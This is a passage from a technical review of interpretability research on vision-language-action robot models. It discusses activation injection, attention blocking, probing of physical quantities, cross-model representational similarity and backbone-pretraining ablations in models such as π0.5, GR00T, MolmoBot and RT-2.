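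The GR00T result is probably the best evidence here that inherited features drive actions. Grant and colleagues describe GR00T's Eagle backbone as frozen, and they made their edit at layer 6 of that backbone. If Eagle stayed frozen throughout robot training, all its features come from the VLM, including the ones that selected the goal. The main uncertainty is whether the developers of the public checkpoints also kept Eagle frozen during fine-tuning.

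This still doesn't show that the robot uses the meaning of the words. All ten goals were in the fine-tuning data, so the action module could have learned to link each instruction to one trained behaviour, much as the policy in the Greek experiment might have memorized ten sentences. A more informative test would use a goal whose meaning the VLM learned in pretraining but which the robot was never trained to carry out.

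### Replaying one task in another scene

Activation injection tests what a model does when recorded activations conflict with the current scene. Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it successfully performed one task (the source). They then gave the model a different scene and task (the destination) and overwrote its activations at each step with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two layers of the action expert at all 50 action positions.

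To score the result, they compared the direction of the robot's action $a_t$ at each step with the actions from normal runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t, a_t^{B})$$

A positive value means the action was closer to the source task. If the two cosines differed by 0.05 or less, Grant and colleagues counted the comparison as a tie and left it out of the main score. For example, an action with a cosine of 0.80 for the source task and 0.10 for the other would count for the source, while one with cosines of 0.42 and 0.40 would be a tie. The override rate is the percentage of the remaining comparisons that favour the source.

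| Model | Override, without ties | Override, with ties | Destination task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 (gripper velocity) | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 (gripper velocity) | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

π0.5 followed the source task's actions in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. Grant and colleagues conclude that the model has learned motor programs tied to absolute positions in the workspace, which it replays without checking where the objects are.

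The differences between the models are hard to interpret. For X-VLA and GR00T, the column with ties uses the velocity of the gripper instead of the action vector, and this change lowers GR00T's override rate from 57.0 to 6.7 percent. SmolVLA's 52.1 percent is the average of 78.6 percent for injection into the expert and 25.6 percent for injection into the VLM. Because of SmolVLA's software, the researchers could replace only the output of each feed-forward step, not the whole activation. SmolVLA may have resisted the injection partly because the injection was weaker, so the result doesn't establish Grant and colleagues' suggestion that its interleaved layers protect it.

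When a random direction of the same magnitude was injected into π0.5, the actions were closer to the source task in 50 percent of 50 episodes, and in 45.5 percent of 200 episodes in a repeat, with no allowance for ties. Rates near 50 percent are expected when the movements resemble neither task. The content of the injected activations clearly matters in π0.5, but an override rate near 50 percent in another model could result from disrupted movement.

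### Why the replay was almost guaranteed

There is a more basic reason to be cautious about the 99.6 percent figure. No later layer of π0.5's expert can correct the injected activations, so they fix the flow-matching velocity. In the source run, the velocities carried the noise $\epsilon_A$ to the action $A_{\text{source}}$. Applying the same velocities to new noise $\epsilon_B$ gives

$$A_{\text{out}} = \epsilon_B + (A_{\text{source}} - \epsilon_A)$$

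This formula does not include the new scene or instruction. Grant and colleagues derive it and report that the output exactly matched the source action when they also reused the source run's noise.

Any flow-matching policy would replay the recording under this intervention, even one that normally tracked objects perfectly. The replay would also end near the same coordinates if the gripper started from a similar pose, because π0.5's commands in LIBERO are movements relative to the gripper's current position. The experiment therefore shows that the expert's last layers determine the action, but it can't show that the policy normally ignores where objects are.

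Weaker injections leave some of the live computation in place. When the injected activations made up a quarter of the mixture at each of the two layers, π0.5 still completed the destination task in 19 of 35 episodes, and 4 episodes resembled the source. When they made up half, 34 of 35 episodes resembled the source. Because the mixing happened twice, roughly three-quarters of the final activation came from the source in that case. The recorded actions seem to take over gradually, as one would expect from blending two sets of commands.

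Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a physical UR10e arm, using a copy of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When they told the arm to put a plush toy in a bowl but injected the activations for stacking blocks, it reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they told it to stack blocks but injected the activations for the toy task, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. The arm never performed the task it hadn't been told to do when nothing was injected, and did so once in 48 trials when they injected a random direction.

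They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the injection, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. If another block was there, the arm picked it up and released it at the recorded destination. Otherwise, the gripper closed without grasping anything.

Without the injection, the same policy reached the object in its new position, which shows that it could use its cameras to find an object that had moved. The replay caused the failure in the 50 trials, as the formula predicts.

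Ordinary runs give better evidence that robot models rely on fixed positions. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, where moving objects a short distance cut π0.5's success from at least 92 percent to between 8 and 38 percent, and cut OpenVLA's and π0's to zero. They also found a LIBERO-Long task that π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but completed from 23 and 20 of the 25 layouts in the neighbouring groups. Relying on fixed positions is therefore a weakness of some fine-tuned models, although the UR10e policy shows that it isn't universal.

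### Blocking the routes between words, images and actions

To study which inputs the action tokens depend on, Shi and colleagues blocked attention between groups of tokens. They set the chosen attention weights to zero in every layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each percentage below comes from 200 episodes.

| Model | What the researchers blocked | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
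| π0.5 | Nothing | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Actions reading text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Actions reading images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Text and images reading each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | Text and images reading each other, and actions reading text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | Nothing | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Actions reading text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
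| OpenVLA | Actions reading images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

π0.5 mostly survives when its action tokens can't read the text, while OpenVLA fails completely. Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a route from images to actions, and that this limits the role of language.

The LIBERO-Goal results, however, suggest that language matters a great deal. π0.5 still chose the right goal among ten when its action expert couldn't attend to the text, so information about the goal must have reached the action expert another way. When text and image tokens couldn't attend to each other, success fell to 11.5 percent, close to random choice, even though the action expert could still attend to the instruction directly. Most likely, the image tokens take in information from the instruction inside the backbone and then pass the goal to the action expert.

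OpenVLA can't work this way, because its image tokens never receive information from the text. Only the text tokens (and later the action tokens) can carry the instruction, and the text tokens can also gather information from the images. Blocking the text tokens removes the instruction, some image information, and the fixed wording that surrounds every instruction, so we can't tell from OpenVLA's complete failure which of these losses caused it.

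The same problem applies to π0.5's drop to 39.0 percent on LIBERO-Long. Blocking all text lowered its success rate by about 14 points on average across the four suites. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the words of the instruction in a separate test, the rate fell by 1.3 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from blocking the two formatting tokens, which mark the beginning and end of the text and have no meaning for the task.

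A collapse after blocking attention can reflect interference as well as missing information. In the table, blocking attention between text and image tokens reduced π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long to zero, but also blocking attention from the actions to the text raised it to 71.5 percent. If missing information were the only problem, removing the text as well shouldn't have helped. Text tokens processed without access to the images may have unusual activations that disrupt the action expert.

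### Changing part of the instruction

In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made smaller changes to instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer model in Nvidia's GR00T series. They used five kinds of change:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
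- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and ran each model with the original and the changed instruction. Then they used activation patching to find where the difference mattered. In this method, researchers copy the activation $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ from the original run into the changed run and measure how the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ responds:

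$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \mathcal{L}\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{original}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(a_\ell^{\text{changed}}\big)$$

A strongly negative effect means restoring the layer brings the prediction closer to the recorded action. Testing every layer this way takes a lot of computation, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching. The estimates closely matched the real effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so layer-by-layer claims about π0.5 need to be confirmed by direct patching.

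Wording the instruction more generally or naming an absent object had little effect on either model, but removing the instruction had a strong effect, and reversing a direction in it had an even stronger one. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in the early layers where the action module reads from the backbone, partly because the module takes in language only at regular intervals. In π0.5, the effects were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

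The strong reaction to direction words shows that they influence the predicted action. The score doesn't show whether that influence is correct, because Wulff and Cangelosi always measured error against the original demonstration. If "left" were changed to "right" and the model correctly reached right, it would score badly. They acknowledge that their experiments test whether language affects the action, not whether the model interprets it properly.

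The weak reaction to instructions that name absent objects is also ambiguous. Many of the sampled steps come from the middle of a demonstration, when the arm may already be close to the object or holding it. The task is then largely clear from the images, and continuing the movement is a reasonable prediction whatever object the instruction names. Running the same test only on the first steps of each demonstration would leave more room for the instruction to affect the prediction.

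In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the action but changed the overall arrangement of the activations, as measured by CKA, relatively little. CKA can therefore stay nearly the same even when a change matters for behaviour.

### Does the backbone choose the goal while the expert moves the arm?

Grant and colleagues propose that the VLM pathway selects the goal and the expert generates a motor program tied to positions. If the features that select the goal are inherited, web pretraining would help the robot determine what to reach for, but the robot would learn how to reach from demonstrations.

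Several results are consistent with this view. Edits to the backbone restored the chosen goal in four of five models, including one whose backbone was apparently frozen. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the VLM usually made the arm stall. A probe recovered about 4.5 times as much of the robot's physical state from SmolVLA's expert as from its VLM.

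The separation is less clear in π0.5. A classifier identified the goal from the backbone's activations with at most 76.4 percent accuracy, compared with 62.6 percent from the expert's last layer. The expert needs some information about the goal to move the robot towards it, so the modest gap isn't surprising. The proposal also doesn't apply directly to OpenVLA or OFT, which have no separate expert, and the goal edit had almost no effect in OFT.

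The claim that motion comes from newly learned, position-bound programs faces stronger objections. π0.5 almost never succeeded when the expert had no access to the image tokens, so the expert needs visual information from the backbone. Shi and colleagues also covered the target object in the camera images with the background colour, which lowered π0.5's success by 76 points on average. A program that only replayed positions should have been less affected, although hiding the object could also have made the scene harder to recognize. On the UR10e, the uninjected policy found objects that had moved.

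Backbone features can also affect how a robot moves. In π0-FAST, the "slow" and "low" clusters changed the speed and height of the robot's movement while the goal stayed the same, which shows that language can influence more than the choice of goal. This doesn't contradict Grant and colleagues' account, which concerns models with a separate action expert, because π0-FAST doesn't have one.

The evidence that inherited semantics determine the robot's goal is weaker than the evidence that the backbone does. π0.5 carried out tasks it was told not to do, and both models in Wulff and Cangelosi's study reacted little when an instruction named something that wasn't there. A robot that has learned to match familiar sentences to familiar tasks would behave this way even if its VLM encoded the meaning of every word. RT-2's ability to reach for icons that never appeared in its robot data is better evidence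 that a robot uses meaning, but Brohan and colleagues didn't trace which features were responsible.

One experiment could test both whether π0.5 inherited a feature from PaliGemma and whether that feature drives the robot's actions. Researchers could run the original PaliGemma on a robot scene, once with an instruction and once with filler words, and add the difference in activations to π0.5 at the same layer. If this steered the robot to the right goal about as well as π0.5's own direction, while a random direction of equal strength failed, then a feature that existed before robot training would be driving the robot's choice. Repeating the test with an instruction that the robot had never practised would show whether the feature represents the instruction's meaning or only identifies a familiar sentence.

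## Which internal structures recur across robot models, and what explains them?

A model controlling a robot arm has to track physical quantities such as the gripper's position and the distance to the object, whatever its instructions. These quantities are therefore a good place to look for any internal structure that separately trained robot models share. The most detailed study so far, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026), maps seven quantities inside MolmoBot in simulation, then looks for most of them in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 on real robot images.

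### What a sweep adds to a probe

The study separates two questions: whether a model represents a quantity at all, and what shape the activations trace as the quantity changes. A linear probe answers only the first. Suppose a model represents a quantity $t$ by three numbers:

$$\varphi(t) = (t,\ \cos t,\ \sin t)$$

A probe can recover $t$ perfectly from the first coordinate, but the activations form a helix. Shifting an activation along the first axis would change the probe's reading but also move the activation off the helix, to a point the model never produces by itself.

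To find the shape, the researchers change one quantity and hold everything else fixed, which they call a controlled sweep. In a simulator, for example, they can set the wrist to 39 different angles, leave the other joints alone, and each time redraw both camera images and record the activations. For positions, they teleport the arm or the object. They test every probe on simulated houses it was not trained on.

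MolmoBot suits this method because its backbone and action expert receive different information. The backbone gets the instruction, plus images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The action expert gets the joint angles and reads from the backbone at every layer, but sends nothing back.

### Position and distance

The researchers placed the arm in ten poses and the target object in five positions in each of 945 scenes. Three directions in the backbone's activations were enough to recover the gripper's position with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and three others recovered the target's position with an $R^2$ of 0.75. The number of directions is partly a result of the method, since a linear probe for three coordinates can't use more than three. The subspaces also roughly preserve the layout of the world, which is more informative. Rotating the gripper's movement and scaling it uniformly predicts the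 shift in activations quite well, and straight paths in the room stay nearly straight in the subspaces.

The figure for the target is overstated, because table height varies between scenes and a probe can partly guess it by recognizing the scene. Within a scene, the $R^2$ for the target falls to 0.57, while the gripper's stays at 0.92. The backbone also seems to compute this position specifically for the object the instruction names. The position becomes readable at the instruction's tokens between layers 12 and 21, and a probe trained on all visible objects didn't follow the target when it moved.

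MolmoBot represents near and far distances to the target in different sets of activation directions. One probe was trained on distances below 15 centimetres and another on distances from 15 to 70 centimetres. Erasing the 32 directions that predicted far distances reduced the $R^2$ for far distances from 0.84 to almost zero, while the $R^2$ for near distances stayed at 0.71. Erasing the directions that predicted near distances produced the reverse pattern.

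They also trained a coarse probe, with every distance below 15 centimetres raised to 15, and a fine probe, with every distance above 15 lowered to 15. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because two copies of the same probe, trained on different halves of the houses, had a cosine of only about 0.23. The procedure doesn't create the separation by itself, since it gave a cosine of 0.95 on artificial activations that encoded distance along one direction. But the artificial data must have been much less noisy than the real activations, and the erasure test seems to be the better evidence.

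The study suggests that limited numerical precision causes the split, since a single direction would have to cover a range of 70 centimetres and still distinguish differences of one centimetre. This is plausible but untested. The split could also come from the use of two cameras, because the wrist camera shows the last few centimetres in detail and the fixed camera shows the whole approach. Hiding one camera at a time would show whether each code depends on a different view.

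### Contact and task phase

A linear classifier on the backbone's activations predicted whether the gripper was touching the target with 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for always guessing the more common answer. In normal runs, contact happens at a predictable moment, so the classifier might only have learned the timing. A second test therefore teleported objects into the gripper early, or out of it during a grasp. The same classifier still performed well above chance, which suggests that the model represents contact itself.

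The representation of task phase was more fragile. A classifier applied to the action expert could distinguish reaching, grasping, transporting and placing with 92 percent accuracy, averaged over the four phases. MolmoBot normally sees the current image and one from eight steps earlier. When the researchers showed it the current image twice, as if the arm had stopped, the decoded phase during reaching shifted towards grasping, and the share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. Repeating the image during placing lowered that share by 68 points.

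The proposed explanation is that the arm in MolmoBot's demonstrations stops when the gripper opens or closes, so the model treats stillness as a sign that the next phase has begun. Physics doesn't require this pause, so if another model reacted in the same way, the first explanation to consider would be shared patterns in robot data. Phase can also be read from π0.5 and MolmoAct2, but those models received only one image per camera, so the test of replacing an earlier image couldn't be run on them.

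### Why the wrist angle forms an arc

In the activations of MolmoBot's action expert, the wrist angle forms an open arc, although one might expect a circle because a full turn brings the wrist back to where it started. The joint runs from −172.8° to +172.8°, so its two extreme poses are only about 14° apart physically, but their activations are far apart.

The study's abstract attributes the arc to the joint's limits. The input format could also explain it, because the expert receives the angle as a raw number. The readings −172.8 and +172.8 are the farthest apart the joint can produce, even though they describe almost the same pose.

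The researchers overrode the limit in simulation and drove the joint through several full turns. After each turn, the camera images were identical to those at the start, and only the joint reading had changed. The backbone's activation returned exactly to its starting point, but the expert's did not, even after later turns.

The backbone's activations were guaranteed to return to their original values, because identical images and text produce identical activations. The expert's activations did not return, which shows that it responds to the raw joint reading and doesn't treat readings 360° apart as equivalent. However, MolmoBot had no training examples beyond the joint's limits, so training didn't require it to learn that equivalence. The test covers only one pose in one house, and it can't show whether the result comes from the robot's body or the format of the joint reading, since the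 limited joint and the raw reading were both present throughout training.

Comparing MolmoBot's backbone with its expert shows that the input matters. Both learned from the same demonstrations, but the backbone receives information about the wrist only through the cameras. Its trace of the wrist angle is weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.31 compared with 0.87 in the expert, and the two ends of the sweep lie close together.

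The body could still contribute. At +170° the wrist can't turn another 20° in the same direction, while at −170°, which looks similar, it easily can. A good policy has to tell these poses apart even though they are near neighbours on a circle. Training four versions of the policy would separate the two causes:

| | Expert receives the raw angle | Expert receives the angle's sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|
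| Joint stops at ±172.8° | open arc, as in MolmoBot | ends far apart only if the limit matters |
| Joint turns without limit | fails to close only if the format matters | circle |

Inheritance and the format probably both play a part, though the format has more evidence behind it so far. The expert's arc can't have been inherited from the VLM, because the VLM never received joint readings.

### Editing a belief and editing an action

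Reading a quantity from a model doesn't show whether it is the model's estimate of the current situation or part of the command it is about to give. The study calls the first a belief and the second an action, and tells them apart by editing the quantity and observing how the robot responds.

Suppose a policy is turning the wrist from 10° to 30°. If an edit makes the model represent the wrist as already at 50°, the policy should turn it back. Editing the model's representation of its current state therefore pushes behaviour in the opposite direction to the edit, while editing its representation of an action pushes behaviour in the same direction.

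No fixed vector can edit the wrist angle, because the direction that corresponds to further rotation changes along the arc. The researchers instead trained a small network to map the activations onto an exact circle and back. They could then rotate a point on the circle by a chosen angle and add the resulting change to the expert's activations.

In seven scenes, researchers made single edits of 20° or 40° in either direction to MolmoBot's internal wrist angle. For each degree they wrote in, the next predicted movement turned the wrist about a third of a degree the other way. When they repeated the edit at every prediction over 32 steps, the wrist ended up turned by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle, again the opposite way. The internal angle thus behaves like an estimate of the wrist's current angle, which the model's movements correct for. The sample is small, and the single-edit result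 leaves out an eighth scene in which the wrist was already turning strongly.

For the gripper, the researchers worked backwards from the output, a method called pullback. At each of many moments they searched for a vector $\delta$ to add to the expert's activations, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = w_g\,\overline{(g-g^{*})^2} + w_a\,\overline{(u-\bar u)^2} + w_s\,\overline{(\Delta u)^2} + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

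Here $g$ is the gripper command and $g^{*}$ is the opposite of the command the model was going to give. The arm commands are $u$, the current joint angles are $\bar u$, and $\Delta u$ is the change in the arm commands from one step to the next. The bars denote averages, and $w_g$, $w_a$, $w_s$ and $\lambda$ weight the terms. The best $\delta$ reverses the gripper command, keeps the arm still and is as small as possible.

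The search looked for edits that flip the gripper command, so the flips are expected, and the finding is the direction of these edits. In a late layer, edits for closing the gripper pointed from the cluster of open-gripper states towards the cluster of closed-gripper states, and edits for opening it pointed the opposite way. A single direction accounted for about 70 percent of the edits' variance, although using that direction alone also disturbed the arm. In an earlier layer, the edits flipped the command without pointing from one cluster to the other.

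The backbone also has a readable feature with little influence. A probe predicted the gripper command from layer 20 with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and the command remained readable in deeper layers. But by layer 28, editing its representation flipped the gripper no more often than control edits did.

Comparing robot models only with probes could make their features seem more universal than they are. For example, two models might both have a readable direction for the gripper, but one might use it as an estimate of the gripper's state and the other as a command.

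### The same structures on real robot images

The researchers then ran MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 on DROID recordings. They used 3,321 moments from 100 episodes for most quantities and about 2,000 further episodes for distance and phase. Real recordings don't include the exact positions of objects, so they measured distance to the place where the gripper later closed.

Every structure that could be measured reappeared in some form. Probes recovered the gripper's position with an $R^2$ between 0.78 and 0.92, and the wrist angle with an $R^2$ between 0.52 and 0.69. In all three models, far distances spread out along the coarse probe's direction and near distances along the fine probe's direction. In both π0.5 and MolmoAct2, a single direction flipped the gripper command in about 95 percent of attempts, though it accounted for 59 percent of the edits' variance in π0.5 and only 31 percent in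 MolmoAct2.

To compare two models, the researchers took the readings of their probes at the same moments and looked for the rotation and change of scale that best matched one set to the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of readings, after subtracting the averages and scaling each matrix to length 1. The similarity is then

$$s = \Big(\sum_j \sigma_j(X^{\top}Y)\Big)^2$$

where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. A score of 1 means that the two sets have exactly the same shape. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels gave 0.00 to 0.02 for the gripper and distance, and 0.11 to 0.18 for position and the wrist. Every pair of models scored above these levels. Agreement was highest for the gripper and lowest for the wrist.

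### How much of the agreement is built in?

According to the study's appendix, part of the agreement is built in because each model's probes learn to predict the same labels. To see how large this part could be, suppose the quantity is a single number and each model's probe predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.8, but the two probes' errors are unrelated. The two probes' predictions then have a correlation of 0.8, and the formula gives a similarity of 0.64. With an $R^2$ of 0.6, the similarity would be 0.36. The wrist might therefore score lowest only because it is harder to decode.

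Shuffled labels can't show whether the models share more than the ability to decode the same quantity, because a probe trained on them decodes nothing. A stricter control would keep each probe's accuracy and shuffle only its errors between moments. If the real similarity were still higher than the similarity under this control, the models would share something more.

The comparison also mixes different parts of the models, since the results for gripper position and wrist angle come from the action expert in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 but from the backbone in π0.5. MolmoBot's expert receives the joint angles, which determine the gripper's position, so finding that position there is little evidence that the model works it out from images. Mixing parts could also have lowered the agreement between models on wrist angle, because MolmoBot's own expert and backbone represent it so differently.

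The open arc hasn't been shown to recur across models. In π0.5 and MolmoAct2, activations traced a semicircular arc as an operator turned a real wrist from −79° to +84°, but a model that represented the wrist as a circle would also produce a semicircle over that 163° range. In π0.5's action expert, even this arc appeared only when the researchers fixed the random noise and looked at an intermediate step of flow matching.

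### Could the VLMs have had these structures already?

The study doesn't test inheritance, because it includes no measurements on a VLM before robot training. It does cite earlier work which found that the kind of vision models robot models build on already represent position with several dimensions. A next step would be to run PaliGemma and the two Molmo2 models on the same images, which would take little compute because it needs no robot training.

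Results from MolmoBot hint at what such a test might find. Contact and gripper position were both readable in the first layer of the backbone, contact from the wrist camera's image patches. The vision encoder stayed frozen during robot training, so very little robot-trained computation lies between the inherited features and these readings. The position of the named object is readable only in the middle layers, and might come from robot training or from Molmo2's earlier training in pointing at objects.

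MolmoBot and π0.5 are the most informative pair, because MolmoAct2 shares a VLM family with MolmoBot and probably DROID training with π0.5. MolmoBot learned only in simulation, so shared robot recordings can't explain the features it has in common with π0.5. The other three explanations remain possible: both models work here with a Franka arm in similar scenes, both have an action expert that reads from the backbone layer by layer, and their VLMs may have had the features from the start.

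Evidence from OpenVLA could narrow this down, because it has no action expert and comes from yet another VLM, Prismatic. According to Grant and colleagues, *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) used probes to find signs of a world model, an internal representation of the environment's state and how it changes. This suggests that such structure doesn't depend on a separate action expert. Running the same probes on Prismatic would show whether OpenVLA learned this structure from robot training or inherited it.

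### World models with different eyes

One way to test convergence is to start networks from different visual features, train them on the same task and check whether they become more alike. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* does this with small networks, each made up of a frozen, pretrained vision encoder and a six-layer transformer called the predictor. The predictor learns to predict the features of the next camera image from the encoder's features for recent images and the robot's actions.

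The researchers used the transformers DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE as encoders, along with ResNet, an older convolutional network. They trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and pushing a block. During training, they measured how many nearest neighbours each predictor shared with a fully trained reference predictor, which used the smallest DINOv2 model. The overlap rose clearly on most tasks for SigLIP and MAE, but stayed low for ResNet.

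The encoders already resembled one another somewhat, so the predictors may have inherited their similarity. The researchers compared the encoders, then the predictors after one pass through the data, then the predictors after ten. The overlap usually fell after one pass and often recovered by the tenth, while the predictors didn't generally become more like their own encoders. This is good evidence that training on a common task can create shared structure that the networks did not inherit. The comparison doesn't establish that physics is the cause, because the predictors also shared their data and architecture. With longer training, the overlap rose for some models and fell for others, so there is no sign that they steadily converge on one representation.

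ResNet's failure to converge may have more to do with format than with poor planning, since its features don't fit the patch-by-patch layout that the other encoders supply. Its predictor was the worst at planning in four of the five tasks, which could explain the failure if physical constraints force features only on networks that succeed. But in the maze task, the ResNet model succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models, and still had the least overlap with the reference. Planning about equally well evidently didn't require the same neighbourhood structure.

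The researchers also tested whether parts of different predictors were interchangeable, and found that it depended on the pairing. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters between them. With DINOv2 in front and SigLIP behind, the combination succeeded in 90 percent of maze trials and 62 percent of trials on a harder task with a wall. With DINOv2 in front and MAE behind, success on the wall task was 42 percent. With MAE in front, it was at most 2 percent, compared with 56 percent for the whole MAE model.

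### Human hands and robot grippers

Researchers can also test what a shared structure depends on by changing the body, and a human hand differs more from a robot arm than another robot arm does. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mixture of robot demonstrations and recordings of people doing household tasks. The people wore cameras, and software converted their hand movements into the format used for the robot's gripper.

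The researchers repeated this fine-tuning from several starting points. One was the VLM with no robot pretraining. The others had trained on 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's data for the target robots, and the last had also trained on data from other robots. The researchers then plotted activations from the end of the backbone with t-SNE. Human and robot examples formed separate groups when fine-tuning started from the VLM alone, and the groups overlapped more as the robot pretraining became more varied.

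Every model had the same fine-tuning data and action format, so the difference must come from robot pretraining. Web pretraining apparently wasn't enough to produce the shared representation, even though the web presumably contains many pictures of hands doing housework. The pattern fits Huh and colleagues' argument that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them.

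The plots are weak evidence by themselves, because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and Kareer and colleagues don't report a similarity score. They also averaged the backbone's first 200 outputs, which they say correspond roughly to the task. The overlap may mean that the model represents "sort the eggs" in the same way for a person and a robot, but still represents the hand and the gripper differently. Training a classifier to tell human from robot examples at each level of pretraining would measure the overlap more directly.

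The robots' behaviour supports the same conclusion as the plots. With full pretraining, adding the human recordings raised success at tidying spices in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32 to 71 percent. It also raised accuracy at sorting eggs by colour from 57 to 78 percent, although no robot demonstration had shown sorting. With no robot pretraining, or with 25 percent of the variety, the human recordings didn't help. More variety probably also meant more pretraining data, so the amount of data may explain part of the effect.

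### Where the models differ

Grant and colleagues found differences between robot models that seem hard to reconcile with a common internal organization. They ran each model with its activations at one layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. One autoencoder reconstructed each action token separately, while another reconstructed the average over the tokens and used that result for every token. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over layers and LIBERO suites.

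| Model and part | No replacement | Each token separately | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OFT, language model | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA, action transformer | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, diffusion transformer | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |

Averaging makes π0.5's 50 action tokens identical, which removes the differences between approaching an object, gripping it and finishing the task. Poor reconstruction did not cause this loss, since the reconstructions explained more than 95 percent of the variance in the averages.

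The replacement's lack of effect on SmolVLA is weak evidence because the researchers replaced only the output of each feed-forward step in this model, as in the injection experiments. Its tokens therefore kept most of their differences from one another. Until someone performs the same replacement in both models, the contrast between them is better evidence about the method than about how the two models represent actions.

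The results in the other rows also depend on the method. Averaging no longer ruined OFT when the researchers used a gentler technique that keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For X-VLA and GR00T, Grant and colleagues report in one place that averaging is harmless only with this gentler technique, and in another that all the averaging scores come from full replacement.

Experiments on restoring a missing instruction show a clearer difference between π0.5 and SmolVLA. A single direction averaged across tokens was enough for π0.5 but failed in all 150 episodes with SmolVLA, which needed a separate change at each token. Both models represent the goal, but they spread it over the tokens differently. In X-VLA, the effect of averaging differs between parts of the model. Averaging apparently works in its action transformer, but restoring a goal through its language pathway succeeded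 in 54 of 90 episodes with separate tokens and only 2 of 90 with averaged ones.

The models also differ in how much their performance depends on single features. In most layers of π0.5's action expert and GR00T's diffusion transformer, at least 40 percent of the tested feature-task pairs were critical, meaning that removing the feature lowered the task's success rate by at least 50 percentage points. In OFT and X-VLA, fewer than 10 percent were critical in almost every layer. π0.5 and X-VLA both generate actions by flow matching, so models that generate actions the same way can still be organized differently inside.

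Two models can represent the same quantity but distribute it differently over tokens, so these differences are compatible with the recurring geometry, though they limit what it covers. For the cross-model comparison of gripper position and wrist angle on DROID, the researchers averaged π0.5's activations over all image tokens at layer 7 of the backbone. Averaging removes the differences between tokens, and Grant and colleagues found that the policy fails without those differences at that depth. Comparing them across models would be harder, because the models divide images into patches differently and their tokens don't line up.

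## What happens when the pretrained backbone is removed or replaced?

If a robot model depends on features inherited from a VLM, starting it from random weights should make it worse, and starting it from a different VLM might change its performance. Researchers have tested both, and have also frozen or removed parts of the backbone. Nearly all of these studies measure success rates, which are better evidence of how much pretraining helps than of why it helps.

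### RT-2 without web pretraining

In 2023, Brohan and colleagues trained the PaLI-X version of RT-2 in three ways: from random weights, from the VLM's weights with robot data only, and from the VLM's weights with co-training on robot and web data. They tested the models on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments. The 5-billion-parameter model succeeded 9 percent of the time when trained from random weights, 42 percent with robot data only, and 44 percent with co-training. The 55-billion-parameter model reached 52 percent with robot data only and 63 percent with co-training. They didn't train the larger model from random weights because the smaller one had done so badly that way.

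Pretraining added 33 points at the smaller size. Co-training added only 2 points at that size but 11 at the larger one. Brohan and colleagues attribute these gains to less forgetting.

The 9 percent success rate of the model trained from random weights is a weak baseline, because 5 billion parameters is a lot to learn from one collection of robot demonstrations. RT-1, a 35-million-parameter transformer with no VLM, learned from the same robot data and matched RT-2 on familiar tasks. In unfamiliar conditions it succeeded roughly 30 percent of the time, about half RT-2's rate, but still generalized better than the large model trained from random weights. Pretraining clearly made the large network trainable on limited robot data, but this comparison can't show which features were responsible, or whether particular features mattered at all.

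### Nine VLMs in one robot policy

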